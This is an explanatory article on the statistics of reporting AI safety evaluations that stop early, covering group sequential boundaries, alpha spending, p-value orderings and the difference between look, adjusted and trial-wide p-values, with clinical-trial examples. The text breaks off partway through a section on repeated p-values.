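# How to report an AI safety evaluation that was stopped early

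## Why looking at results early changes what a p-value means

An AI safety evaluation is a test that measures how often an AI model does something harmful, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. The evaluator, who may work for the model's developer or for an outside group, normally decides in advance how much testing to do. Some evaluators also look at the results partway through and stop if the answer already seems clear. The developer then has to report the result in the model card, the document that it publishes with the model and that includes the safety results. (Developers call the long versions system cards.)

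Medical researchers often stop clinical trials early, so they have faced the same reporting problem for decades. Wikipedia's article on the Pocock boundary, an early-stopping rule that the medical statistician Stuart Pocock introduced in 1977, gives an example. Researchers plan five analyses of a trial and stop after the third because the p-value is 0.01, but they report the overall p-value as "<0.05 and not as 0.01". This confuses many people, because a smaller p-value normally means stronger evidence and the researchers seem to be discarding some of theirs. The article lists this confusion among the method's disadvantages.

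### What an evaluation run tests

In an evaluation run, a model attempts each of a set of prompts or tasks one or more times, and a grader marks every attempt. The grader may be a person, a program that checks answers, or another AI model. Evaluators often allow several attempts at the same prompt because a model's answers are usually partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. The result is a count of harmful answers out of the total number of attempts.

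To generalise from that count to the model's behaviour, the evaluator starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may give grounds to reject. In a safety test, the sensible null hypothesis is that the model gives harmful answers at or above some unacceptable rate. Suppose the evaluator sets that rate at 10%, and the model gives no harmful answers to 30 prompts. If the true rate were 10% and each answer were independent of the others, the probability of this result would be 0.9^30, or about 0.042.

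That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the model is unsafe, so it can't give the probability that the model is unsafe, although people often read the p-value that way.

Before the run, the evaluator also picks a limit, usually 0.05, and will call the model safe only if the p-value falls below it. The limit caps the rate of type I errors, which occur when the evaluator declares a result even though the null hypothesis is true. In a safety test, this means calling an unsafe model safe. If the evaluator analyzes the results only once, at the end of the run, a limit of 0.05 keeps this mistake to at most one in twenty unsafe models.

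### Why evaluators stop early

An interim look is a planned analysis of the results so far, made before the evaluation run is complete. It is unrelated to a training checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. During an evaluation run, the model stays fixed and only the number of graded answers grows. The calculations below do not cover testing a series of checkpoints, because each checkpoint is a different model.

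Evaluators stop at an interim look mostly for practical reasons. Long tasks cost money to run and grade, expert graders are scarce, and a release date may be close. If the first half of a run has already settled the question, the second half adds little. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, a paper on trial design, gives similar reasons for medical trials, where stopping early limits patients' exposure to harmful treatments, brings good treatments into use sooner and cuts costs.

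Allowing a trial to stop early can greatly reduce the number of patients it needs. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, compared trial designs that all had a 90% chance of detecting a treatment effect of a given size. When the effect was real, a design with five looks at the data needed about 31% fewer patients on average than a design with a single analysis at the end. Trials that used the five-look design but never stopped early needed about 21% more patients than the single-analysis design. Adding more than five looks reduced the average number of patients almost no further.

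### How repeated looks inflate the error

Applying the ordinary 0.05 limit at every look can raise the chance of passing an unsafe model above 5%. In the 10% example, 30 prompts with no harmful answers give a p-value of 0.042, so the evaluator could stop there and call the model safe. If one of those 30 answers is harmful, the evaluator could continue to 46 prompts. With no further harmful answers, the ordinary p-value would be 0.048, which is also below the limit. Used alone, either test would pass a model with a 10% harmful rate less than 5% of the time, but an evaluator who uses both gives the model two chances to pass. The probability of no harmful answers in the first 30 is 4.24%, and the probability of exactly one in the first 30 and none in the next 16 is 2.62%, so the total chance of passing is 6.9%.

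Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, a textbook, compare the situation to a dart thrower who hits the target once in ten throws. Nobody would be as impressed as if the first throw had hit. They calculated the type I error rate for different numbers of looks, each at the 0.05 level:

| Number of looks | Looks equally spaced | Worst possible spacing |
|---|---|---|
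| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 99.4% |

Pocock gives the same figures, rounded to 8%, 14% and 19%, for two, five and ten equally spaced looks. They apply to a two-sided test, which can find a difference in either direction, on measurements that follow a bell curve. A safety test is usually one-sided and counts harmful answers, so its exact figures will differ, as the 6.9% above does, but they still rise with the number of looks.

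Anyone can check the ten-look figure by simulation. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, simulates 10,000 trials in which the treatment had no effect. With ten looks, one after every 30 patients, 19% of the trials reached p < 0.05 on at least one look. Using Pocock's stricter threshold at each look brought this back to 5%.

The EQUATOR Network's *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, part of a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives the false-positive rate for five looks at 0.05 as "closer to 19%". With equally spaced looks, the rate is 14% for five and 19% for ten. Some uneven spacings could raise the rate for five looks to 19%, since the maximum is 22.6%, but 14% is the standard figure to quote for five.

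The spacing matters because successive looks share data. The second of two equally spaced looks includes all the data from the first, so a fluke at the first look tends to persist, and the second look adds less risk of a false positive than a fresh test would. Five separate tests would give an error rate of 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, but five equally spaced looks give 14.2% because they share data. If each look comes after vastly more data than the one before, the earlier data makes up very little of the total, which produces the higher rates in the right-hand column of the table. An evaluator who checks after 10 answers, then 100, then 1,000 comes closer to this case. Proschan and colleagues attribute most of the problem to very early looks, when there is little data and the results swing widely.

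Schulz and Grimes (2007), in *Multiplizität in randomisierten Studien II*, illustrate how a p-value can swing during a trial with the example of a committee that analyses the data every six months for five years. The p-value falls below 0.05 at 18 months but never again. If the committee had stopped the trial then, it would have announced an effect that the remaining data did not support.

AI evaluations are more exposed to this problem than trials in one respect, because their results can be checked more often. In Pocock's 1970s survey of cancer trials, investigators who analysed their results early typically did so every four to six months. An evaluation script can recompute the p-value after every graded answer. With a thousand equally spaced looks the error rate is 53%, by Pocock's figures, and with unlimited looks it reaches 100%. Someone who keeps checking until the p-value falls below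 0.05 will therefore eventually succeed, even with a model whose rate of harmful answers is exactly the unacceptable rate. A model far above that rate is much less likely to pass, because its harmful answers soon push the p-value towards 1.

### The same data with a different plan

A p-value depends partly on what the researchers planned to do. Pocock shows this with a real trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. When a third analysis would have been due, the two groups had nearly the same response rate. By the end, one combination had a higher response rate, with a p-value of about 0.04. A researcher who had planned a single analysis would have declared a significant difference. With five planned analyses, the threshold at each has to be 0.0158 to keep the overall error rate at 5%, so 0.04 is not significant, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

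Not every statistician accepts this, as Proschan and colleagues acknowledge. The patients and their tumours were the same in either case, and it can seem perverse for the strength of the evidence to depend on the researchers' intentions. The usual reply is that a p-value depends on the procedure as well as the data. It measures how often the procedure would produce results at least this good if the null hypothesis were true, and a procedure with five chances to stop is different from one with a single chance. An evaluator who dislikes that dependence has a reason to prefer another measure of evidence, but any p-value they report must still account for the looks.

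Readers can only allow for looks at the data that they know about. Schulz and Grimes suggest some warning signs of undisclosed looks: a p-value just below 0.05, a final sample smaller than planned, or an early stop with no stated rule. A model card would make all of these visible if it gave the planned number of prompts beside the actual number. Without the planned number, readers can't tell a run that stopped when the results happened to look good from one that finished.

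### Where "p < 0.05, not 0.01" comes from

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published error rates for repeated tests in 1969, before Pocock published his boundary. In 1974 McPherson summarized the problem in a two-page note for doctors. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note with explaining both the problem and its solution in terms non-statisticians could follow. One of its two tables showed that testing ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%, and the other showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

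Researchers were slow to adopt the advice. In Pocock's survey, 33 of the 40 investigators who replied had already analysed their results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock suggested a simple rule for researchers who expect to look at their results up to ten times. If they stop only at p < 0.01, their chance of a false conclusion is roughly the same as with a single test at p < 0.05.

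This is close to the convention in the Wikipedia example and explains its logic. Over the whole plan, chance alone would produce a p-value of 0.01 at one of several looks up to 5% of the time. But Pocock was describing the error rate of a stopping rule, and did not say how to write up a trial that had stopped under it.

Wikipedia cites a 2005 *Lancet* article by Schulz and Grimes for the reporting convention. The article's 2007 German translation gives a table of thresholds for an overall error of 0.05, including Pocock's 0.016 for each of five looks. It also includes an example of a trial with three planned looks that runs to its end and finishes at p = 0.03. The researchers have to call that result non-significant because the threshold at each look was 0.022. The translation contains neither the convention nor any other guidance on reporting a p-value of 0.01 after an early stop, so unless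 the translators dropped a passage, the citation doesn't support the convention's wording.

In practice, investigators seem to do the opposite. Proschan and colleagues describe a trial much like the disputed one, with five planned looks and a stop at the third, though with a different stopping rule. They write that investigators in that position typically report the ordinary p-value, which is 0.002 in their example. Proschan and colleagues think this overstates the evidence. So "p < 0.05, not 0.01" is a defensible reading of what a Pocock boundary guarantees, but calling it the settled custom of clinical trials would go too far, and some statisticians may not recognise it if an AI developer uses it.

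An evaluator who stops a run at the third of five planned looks, with p = 0.01, could report three numbers. The look p-value (also called the nominal p-value) is 0.01, calculated as if no other looks were planned. The trial-wide bound is 0.05, the limit on type I error that the evaluator set in advance for all five looks together. The adjusted p-value is calculated for the whole design and accounts for the chances to stop at earlier looks. By the method that Proschan and colleagues prefer, it would fall between 0.01 and 0.05.

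## How stopping boundaries hold the overall error rate at the planned level

In the 10% example, giving the model two chances to pass raised the error rate to 6.9%. Extending the second test brings it back under 5%. The first test still has a 4.24% chance of passing a model at the 10% rate. If exactly one of the 30 answers is harmful, the evaluator now continues to 58 prompts instead of 46 and passes the model only if no further answer is harmful. A model at the 10% rate would pass this way 0.74% of the time, so its total chance of passing is 4.98%.

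One harmful answer in 58 has an ordinary p-value of 0.017, so the plan has a threshold of about 0.042 at 30 prompts and a stricter one of about 0.017 at 58. These thresholds form a stopping boundary, which a result must cross at a look for the run to stop with a claim. The evaluator sets the boundary before the run so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of crossing it at one or more looks is at most α (alpha), the trial-wide bound.

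*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the condition for two looks as a formula:

P(Z₁ ≥ c₁) + P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α

Z₁ and Z₂ are the z-statistics at the two looks, and c₁ and c₂ are the thresholds. A z-statistic is the distance between the result and the value under the null hypothesis, measured in standard errors, so a larger z means a smaller p-value. The second term counts only runs that did not cross c₁ at the first look, because the others have already stopped. In the example, the terms are 4.24% and 0.74%. They add up to slightly less than 5% because the number of harmful answers must be a whole number.

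### Why successive results are correlated

The simplest way to meet the condition is to divide α equally among the looks, which for five looks gives a threshold of 0.01 at each. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, always works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But it is stricter than necessary when the looks share data.

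SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, derives the correlation between the running totals at two looks. Suppose the evaluator looks after n answers and again after N. The second total is the first plus the contribution of the new answers, which are independent of the old ones. The covariance of the two totals is therefore the variance of the first, which is n times the variance of a single answer. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two totals, which are proportional to √n and √N, gives a correlation of √(n/N).

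The result halfway through a run has a correlation of 0.71 with the final result, while the result after 10 of 10,000 answers has a correlation of only 0.03. The higher the correlation, the less the second look adds to the overall error rate. Two equally spaced looks can therefore each use a threshold of 0.0294 instead of Bonferroni's 0.025.

*Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (Anderson, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the same correlation pattern for a wide class of tests. Averages, proportions and survival times follow it closely once there is enough data. The pattern depends on the information fraction, the share of the planned data collected so far. Statisticians can therefore calculate a set of thresholds once and use it for many kinds of study, including an AI evaluation that counts harmful answers.

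### Three standard boundaries

Many sets of thresholds satisfy the condition, and they differ in how easily they let a run stop early. The table gives three standard choices for a two-sided test with five equally spaced looks and an overall error rate of at most 0.05. Each entry is the largest unadjusted p-value at which the run can stop and make a claim.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
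|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 | 0.046 |

A one-sided safety test with its overall error rate capped at 0.025 uses half of each Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming threshold. If the cap is 0.05, the one-sided Pocock threshold for five looks is 0.0169.

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easiest, but a run that continues to the end still needs a p-value of 0.0158 or less, so the planned study must be larger. In an example from SISCER's slides, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a given effect needs 165 patients per group if the data are analyzed once. With four looks, it needs 168 per group under an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against using his own procedure.

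Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published their boundary in 1979. It is very strict at first and ends close to the ordinary 0.05 threshold. The z-statistic needed to stop is inversely proportional to the square root of the look number, so with five looks it falls from 4.56 at the first to 2.04 at the last. This is the same as requiring the running total to be a fixed distance from its expected value at every look.

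Suppose an evaluator plans to run 1,000 prompts, with a look at the results after every 200, to show that a model's harmful rate is below 10%, using a one-sided error bound of 0.025. To pass at any look under O'Brien–Fleming, the model must give about 20 fewer harmful answers than a 10% rate would produce. This allows at most 40 at the third look, where the expected number is 60, or 80 at the end, where it is 100. Pocock's boundary allows 42 at the third look but only 77 at the end. These figures use the bell-curve approximation, which is poor at the first O'Brien–Fleming look, where it allows no harmful answers in 200 while an exact calculation allows three.

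John Haybittle proposed a simpler rule in 1971, which Richard Peto and colleagues took up in 1976. Researchers stop early only for an overwhelming result, originally a z-statistic of 3 (p = 0.0027) and in later versions p = 0.001, and otherwise test at nearly the full 0.05 at the end. Keeping the final threshold at 0.05 makes the total error slightly too high. In an example from Anderson and colleagues with interim thresholds of z = 3, the total error is 5.25%, and lowering the final threshold to 0.0474 corrects it. The 0.046 in the table comes from SISCER's slides, which use a cruder correction and subtract 0.001 for each of the four interim looks. This correction works however the looks are spaced, because it only adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests.

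The sudden change in threshold at the end can produce odd decisions. A run with p = 0.002 at the fourth look would have to continue. If worse results then raised the p-value to 0.04 at the final look, the evaluator would declare success on weaker evidence than the run had at the fourth look. SISCER's slides present O'Brien–Fleming as the steepest boundary that avoids this problem.

The run from the previous section that stopped at the third of five looks with p = 0.01 could have stopped there only under Pocock's boundary. With the same answers, the other two boundaries would have required more testing. Under Pocock's boundary, a p-value of 0.015 and one of 0.00001 would both have stopped the run, with the same trial-wide bound of 0.05. The bound limits how often the whole procedure would pass an unsafe model. It does not measure the strength of the evidence in one run, which an adjusted p-value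 is meant to do.

### When a look comes at the wrong time

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds in the table assume exactly five equally spaced looks. Real studies rarely keep to that schedule. In an AI evaluation, some tasks may crash or a grader may return some answers late, so a look planned for 500 answers has only 487.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with alpha spending, which divides the trial-wide bound among the looks according to how much data has been collected. Researchers using this method fix a function α\*(t) rather than the thresholds. The function gives the total error they are willing to have used by information fraction t, and it rises from zero to α when all the planned data is in. At each look, they use the amount of data collected to find the total error allowed so far, then set the threshold so that the error used at this look and all earlier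 ones equals that total.

Lan and DeMets gave functions that approximate the two older boundaries. The Pocock version is α\*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t). The O'Brien–Fleming version, for a one-sided bound of 0.025, is α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. For a two-sided bound of 0.05, the Pocock version spends 0.031 by the halfway point and the O'Brien–Fleming version spends 0.003.

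*Considerations for the planning, conduct and reporting of clinical trials* (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical trial of a treatment meant to prolong survival. The information in such a trial depends on the number of deaths, so the plan schedules one interim look for benefit after 257 deaths and a final analysis after 385. With an O'Brien–Fleming spending function and a two-sided error rate of 0.05, the p-value threshold is 0.012 at the interim look and 0.046 at the final analysis. These add up to 0.058, but the overall error rate is still 5%, because some trials of an ineffective treatment would cross both thresholds and the sum counts them twice.

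The interim data contains 255 deaths instead of the planned 257. The information fraction is therefore slightly lower than planned, so less alpha is available and the threshold falls from 0.012 to 0.0117. To stop for benefit, the trial now needs a hazard ratio (roughly the death rate on the treatment divided by the rate on the control) of 0.729 or lower, instead of 0.731. The observed ratio is 0.689, so the trial stops under either threshold. The researchers chose the formula for setting the threshold in advance, so nobody could pick a more convenient threshold after seeing the results.

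A larger delay changes the thresholds more. *Sequential Analysis* gives an example that uses the Pocock spending function, with looks planned after 66, 132 and 198 participants. If the first look happens after 76 participants instead of 66, its threshold rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the threshold for the second look falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204.

If the final analysis has more or less data than planned, researchers cannot change the thresholds they used at earlier looks. Asikanius and colleagues say researchers should leave the alpha already spent unchanged and recalculate only the final threshold. This works only if the difference from the plan arose by chance. A team that deliberately delays the final analysis because the interim result fell short would raise the type I error rate.

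Alpha spending lets researchers choose the number and timing of interim looks during the study, as long as they don't base those choices on the results. An evaluator can move a look because the graders are on holiday, but not because the last few dozen answers were all harmless. SISCER's slides still recommend setting a schedule beforehand, which makes it easier to show that the results did not influence it.

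Drug regulators are moving towards similar rules. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that coordinates drug regulation internationally, says companies should plan stopping boundaries that control the type I error. The draft also allows methods that let the amount of data at a look differ slightly from the plan, for example to fit the trial monitoring committee's meeting dates.

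### A Pocock boundary for AI models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI evaluation. The IBM Research team used stored results from a public leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The leaderboard covers 31 benchmarks, but the team lists only six datasets as used and gives the full set as 14,400 questions. The tests measured abilities such as reading text in images and answering questions about diagrams, not safety. Each simulated evaluation began with 600 questions and added 100 at a time, and a Pocock spending function set the thresholds.

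The team's most prominent result, an 80% saving in evaluation cost, comes from stopping as soon as the 95% confidence interval for a model's score is within ±2.5 points. Reaching ±2 points took about 30% of the questions, and reaching ±1.5 points took about half.

Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score. An evaluator who decided in advance to use a fifth of the questions would have saved just as much, and the interval would probably have been slightly narrower because it would not need to allow for repeated looks. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a standard method gets more reliability from each question when the sample size is fixed, but their approach spares the evaluator from guessing the right number of questions beforehand.

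The comparisons between models are a better test of early stopping. The procedure usually left at least 60% of the questions unused when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the full set when they differed by less than 1.2 points. Across 1,000 pairs, it found a clear difference in 76%, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The sequential method had an advantage in that comparison because it could continue to all 14,400 questions when a pair was close.

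These experiments measure savings and don't test how often the procedure would find a difference between two equally good models. The error guarantee therefore depends on the theory and its assumptions. The theory assumes independent observations, an assumption that would fail if a safety test counted ten attempts at the same prompt as ten separate observations. The team made no correction for comparing many pairs of models, so the 5% bound applies to each comparison and not to a whole ranking.

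Arviv and colleagues write that a user "can stop for any reason, and the statistical guarantees will hold", but they also assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance. Both can be true if "any reason" means any reason to quit at one of the planned looks. Suppose an evaluator plans ten looks and runs out of money after the fourth. Quitting removes six chances to cross the boundary, so it cannot increase the type I error. But the evaluator can call the model safe only if the result has crossed the boundary. A p-value of 0.03 at the fourth look would not be enough, even though it is below 0.05.

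The same reasoning covers the ±2.5-point rule. If the evaluator builds each interval with the stricter Pocock threshold, there is at least a 95% chance that the intervals from the planned looks all contain the true score. The evaluator can then stop at any of those looks and still rely on the interval.

The guarantee fails if the evaluator adds looks because the results are disappointing. If an evaluator finishes five looks without success and then runs five more batches at the five-look threshold, the error rate will exceed the 5% bound. A spending function does not fix this, because the extra looks depend on the results. It also fails if the evaluator watches every answer arrive and declares a look when the results seem good.

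An evaluator can get some of this freedom by planning a look after every batch. At 100 questions per batch, a full run of the IBM set would have up to 139 looks, with a stricter threshold at each. An evaluator who wants to extend a run indefinitely, or stop it between planned looks because of the results, needs an anytime-valid method, whose error guarantee holds no matter when or why the run stops.

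## What the look p-value, the trial-wide bound and the adjusted p-value each claim

The trial-wide bound limits the error rate of the whole procedure, but readers usually also want to know how strong the evidence from one run is. With a single planned analysis, one p-value serves both purposes. After an early stop it can't, because a p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed, and results from different looks have no obvious ranking.

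### Why the p-value depends on a ranking

The two-look plan from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. A model passes if it gives no harmful answers to the first 30 prompts. If it gives exactly one, it gets 28 more prompts and passes if it gives no further harmful answers, for a total of 1 in 58.

A result of 0 in 30 is better than 1 in 58 by harmful rate (0% against 1.7%), but worse by the ordinary p-value (0.042 against 0.017), because 1 in 58 rests on nearly twice as much data.

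A p-value for the whole plan is the total probability of every outcome at least as favourable as the one observed, so the evaluator must decide whether 0 in 30 or 1 in 58 ranks as more favourable. If the true rate is 10%, the run has a 4.24% chance of ending with 0 in 30 and a 0.74% chance of ending with 1 in 58. For the same data and plan, the p-value for 1 in 58 is therefore 0.050 (the sum of the two) if 0 in 30 ranks higher, but only 0.007 if 0 in 30 ranks lower.

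Likelihood ratios don't always settle which of two results is stronger evidence either. Proschan and colleagues compare a trial that stops halfway with z = 2.40 and one that runs to its end with z = 2.30. For each trial, they calculate how much more probable the result is under a specific treatment effect than under no effect. For a small effect, the log of this ratio is 1.45 for the stopped trial and 1.80 for the completed one, so the completed trial gives stronger evidence. For an effect three times as large, the figures are 2.84 and 2.40, so the stopped trial gives stronger evidence. We can't say which trial's evidence is better because we don't know the true effect size.

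### Four orderings

Statisticians have proposed four main rankings, called orderings. According to *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, no single ordering is the most logical choice. Each can be written in terms of the look number k and the z-statistic at that look, with a larger z meaning a more favourable result. *Accounting for Inconsistent Use of Covariate Adjustment in Group Sequential Trials* (2022) gives simple formulas for equally spaced looks.

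Stagewise ordering treats an earlier boundary crossing as stronger evidence than a later one, regardless of their z-statistics. Between two results at the same look, the one with the larger z-statistic ranks higher. Peter Armitage first proposed this ordering.

Likelihood-ratio ordering ranks results by how much better the best-fitting effect explains the data than the null hypothesis does. Under the bell-curve approximation, the log of the likelihood ratio is z²/2, so the ranking depends only on z, regardless of the look at which the evaluation stopped.

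Sample-mean ordering ranks results by their estimated effects. With equally spaced looks, this is the same as ranking them by z/√k. In a safety test, the result with the lower harmful rate ranks higher.

Score ordering compares z√k, which is proportional to the distance between the running total and its expected value. In a safety test, this distance is how many fewer harmful answers the model gave than would be expected from a model at the unacceptable rate. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires roughly the same distance at every look, so score ordering suits it, just as likelihood-ratio ordering suits Pocock's constant threshold.

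The table applies all four to the two-look plan:

| Ordering | Ranks results by | p-value for 0 in 30 | p-value for 1 in 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagewise | Look, then z | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Likelihood-ratio | z | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| Sample-mean | Harmful rate | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Score | Harmful answers avoided | 0.073 | 0.007 |

The p-value of 0.073 is awkward because it exceeds the test's error limit of 0.05, even though a model with 0 harmful answers in 30 passes the test. A model at the 10% rate would average 3 harmful answers in 30 prompts and 5.8 in 58, so 0 in 30 is 3 below average and 2 in 58 is 3.8 below. Score ordering therefore ranks 2 in 58 above 0 in 30, although 2 in 58 fails the test. This ranking adds the 2.30% chance of getting 2 in 58 to the p-value for 0 in 30.

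### Why most statisticians prefer stagewise ordering

Proschan and colleagues list four properties that a p-value should have in a study with interim looks:

1. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is uniformly distributed, so it is 0.03 or less in 3% of runs, 0.2 or less in 20%, and so on.
2. It agrees with the boundary: it is at or below the trial-wide bound if the result crossed the boundary, and above it otherwise.
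3. It does not depend on the number or timing of looks that never took place.
4. If the run stops at the first look, it equals the ordinary p-value.

All four orderings have the first property, at least for measurements on a continuous scale. Only stagewise ordering has the other three.

If a p-value disagrees with the boundary, the report contradicts itself. The 0.073 above is one example, and likelihood-ratio ordering can produce others. *The SEQTEST Procedure*, a manual page for SAS statistical software, warns that the likelihood-ratio p-value may exceed the significance level even when the result falls in the rejection region. Stagewise ordering avoids this because it follows the boundary look by look. The p-value for a result exactly on the boundary is the total error used up to that look, which never exceeds the trial-wide bound.

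The stagewise p-value doesn't depend on later looks, which is mainly a practical advantage. Proschan and colleagues describe a trial with unpredictable look times that has looks at 15% and 37% of the planned data and stops at the second, with z = 3.60 against a threshold of 3.50. The one-sided stagewise p-value is 0.00016. Calculating the other three p-values requires knowing when the remaining looks would have taken place, and there may be no answer to that once the trial has stopped. An evaluator who used alpha spending and never fixed the later looks would have the same problem.

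It also seems odd for the strength of the evidence to depend on analyses that nobody carried out. With stagewise ordering, the result no longer depends on future looks, but it still depends on past ones. Stagewise ordering therefore only partly answers the objection that evidence should not depend on the researcher's plans.

Stagewise ordering is now the usual choice. The clinical-trial software package rpact uses it to calculate final p-values, according to the help page *Get Final P Value*. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II*, a practical guide, uses it for interval estimates. In the rest of this section, "adjusted p-value" means the stagewise one unless another ordering is named.

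### What changes after a stop at the first look

PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, a page in an online guide to adaptive clinical trials, makes two contradictory statements about trials that stop at the first look. It lists the four properties, cites Proschan and colleagues among its sources, and attributes all four only to stagewise ordering. A highlighted note further down states that after a stop at the first look, any ordering gives the same result as a traditional analysis.

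The list is correct, but the note is wrong. Proschan and colleagues state that the other three orderings lack this property, and they give a counterexample. A two-look trial has a threshold of z = 1.96 halfway through and an almost unreachable threshold of z = 10 at the end. It stops halfway with z = 1.9601. The ordinary and stagewise one-sided p-values are both 0.025, but the likelihood-ratio p-value is 0.042 because that ordering also counts trials that would have continued and reached the same z at the end.

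The note's mistake would matter for an ordinary Pocock design. Suppose a run with five equally spaced looks stops at the first with a two-sided p-value of 0.01. Stagewise ordering gives an adjusted p-value of exactly 0.01, sample-mean ordering about 0.0101, and likelihood-ratio ordering about 0.029. Score ordering gives roughly 0.25, because a run that ended at the last look with a p-value of 0.25 would have the same score. PANDA reports that the literature discourages score ordering because its results may conflict with the decision to stop.

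The reasoning behind the stagewise result is simple for yes-or-no outcomes, which are what most safety tests count. *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* explains that if a trial stops at the first stage, only an equal or better count at that stage would be evidence at least as strong. Any result that might have come later ranks lower, so it adds nothing to the p-value.

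The MAPAC trial, which tested a mistletoe extract in patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, stopped at the first of two planned interim looks, after 220 patients. PANDA reports that the researchers used stagewise ordering and obtained a p-value below 0.0001. An ordinary calculation from the same test statistic, without stagewise ordering, gives the same p-value.

The ordinary p-value calculation is wrong after the second look. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* attributes the error to counting sequences of results that can't occur. In the two-look safety plan, the ordinary p-value for 1 harmful answer in 58 includes the probability of 0 in 58, but a model with no harmful answers in its first 30 would already have passed. The calculation also leaves out most of the probability that the model passes at 30 prompts. It gives 0.017, while the adjusted p-value is 0.050.

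### The disputed case: 0.01, 0.0325 or 0.05

The run in the Wikipedia example stops at the third of five looks with a p-value of 0.01. We assume a two-sided test with equally spaced looks and Pocock's threshold of 0.0158 at each. The adjusted p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of either crossing that threshold at one of the first two looks or continuing to the third and reaching p ≤ 0.01 there.

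The chance of crossing the threshold is 0.0158 at each of the first two looks, for a sum of 0.0316. But the sum counts twice the runs whose results would be over the threshold at both looks, which have a probability of about 0.0041. Subtracting this overlap leaves a 0.0275 chance of crossing at one or both looks.

If no runs had stopped early, 1% of them would have a p-value of 0.01 or less at the third look. About half of these would already have crossed the boundary at the first or second look, so the rest add only 0.0050. The adjusted p-value is therefore 0.0275 + 0.0050, or about 0.0325.

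The three numbers describe different events. If the null hypothesis is true, then:

- A single analysis of this much data, with no other looks, would give a p-value of 0.01 or less 1% of the time.
- A run under this plan would produce a result that ranks at least as high as this one 3.25% of the time.
- A run under this plan would cross the boundary at some look 5% of the time.

The evaluator's procedure could not produce the first event, because the procedure included two earlier looks with a chance to stop at each. Presenting the look p-value of 0.01 as the p-value for the whole run therefore overstates the evidence.

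Because it is calculated this way, the adjusted p-value rises with the number of looks. Under this plan, a look p-value of 0.01 gives an adjusted p-value of 0.01 at the first look, 0.023 at the second, 0.0325 at the third and about 0.047 at the fifth. Likelihood-ratio ordering ignores when the run stopped, so it gives 0.029 at every look. This means that under the null hypothesis, 2.9% of runs would end with a look p-value of 0.01 or less.

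These figures are two-sided. A one-sided safety test would halve them, to 0.005 for the look p-value, about 0.016 for the adjusted p-value and 0.025 for the bound.

### A stop under a stricter boundary

The gap between 0.01 and 0.0325 comes from Pocock's boundary, which uses more than half of the permitted error by the second look, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's boundary has used almost none by then. Suppose a run using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary stops at the second of five looks with p = 0.0005, below the threshold of 0.0013. The run could have stopped earlier only at the first look, where the threshold was 0.000005, so the adjusted p-value can't be more than 0.000505. This is practically the same as the look p-value.

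Under the convention, the evaluator would report this run as "p < 0.05", as in the Pocock case. The report is correct, but the adjusted p-value is a hundredth of the bound. A reader could not tell this run from one that barely crossed the boundary at the final look.

The next table gives all the candidate numbers for both runs, calculated with the bell-curve approximation. The repeated p-value is explained below.

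| | Pocock, stop at look 3 | O'Brien–Fleming, stop at look 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Look p-value | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Adjusted, stagewise | 0.0325 | 0.0005 |
| Adjusted, likelihood-ratio | 0.029 | 0.0009 |
| Adjusted, sample-mean | 0.033 | 0.0005 |
| Adjusted, score | about 0.04 | about 0.03 |
| Repeated p-value | 0.033 | about 0.03 |
| Trial-wide bound | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Proschan and colleagues found the same pattern in their O'Brien–Fleming example, where the one-sided look p-value was 0.002. The adjusted p-value was 0.002 under stagewise and sample-mean ordering, 0.003 under likelihood-ratio ordering and 0.010 under score ordering. In each of these three runs, all the orderings except score ordering gave similar results.

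### The repeated p-value

In a study with one analysis, a p-value can equivalently be defined as the smallest significance level at which the result would still have been significant. Applying this definition to a run with several looks gives the repeated p-value, which rpact's *getRepeatedPValues* defines as the smallest significance level at which the results at a given stage would reject the null hypothesis under the chosen design.

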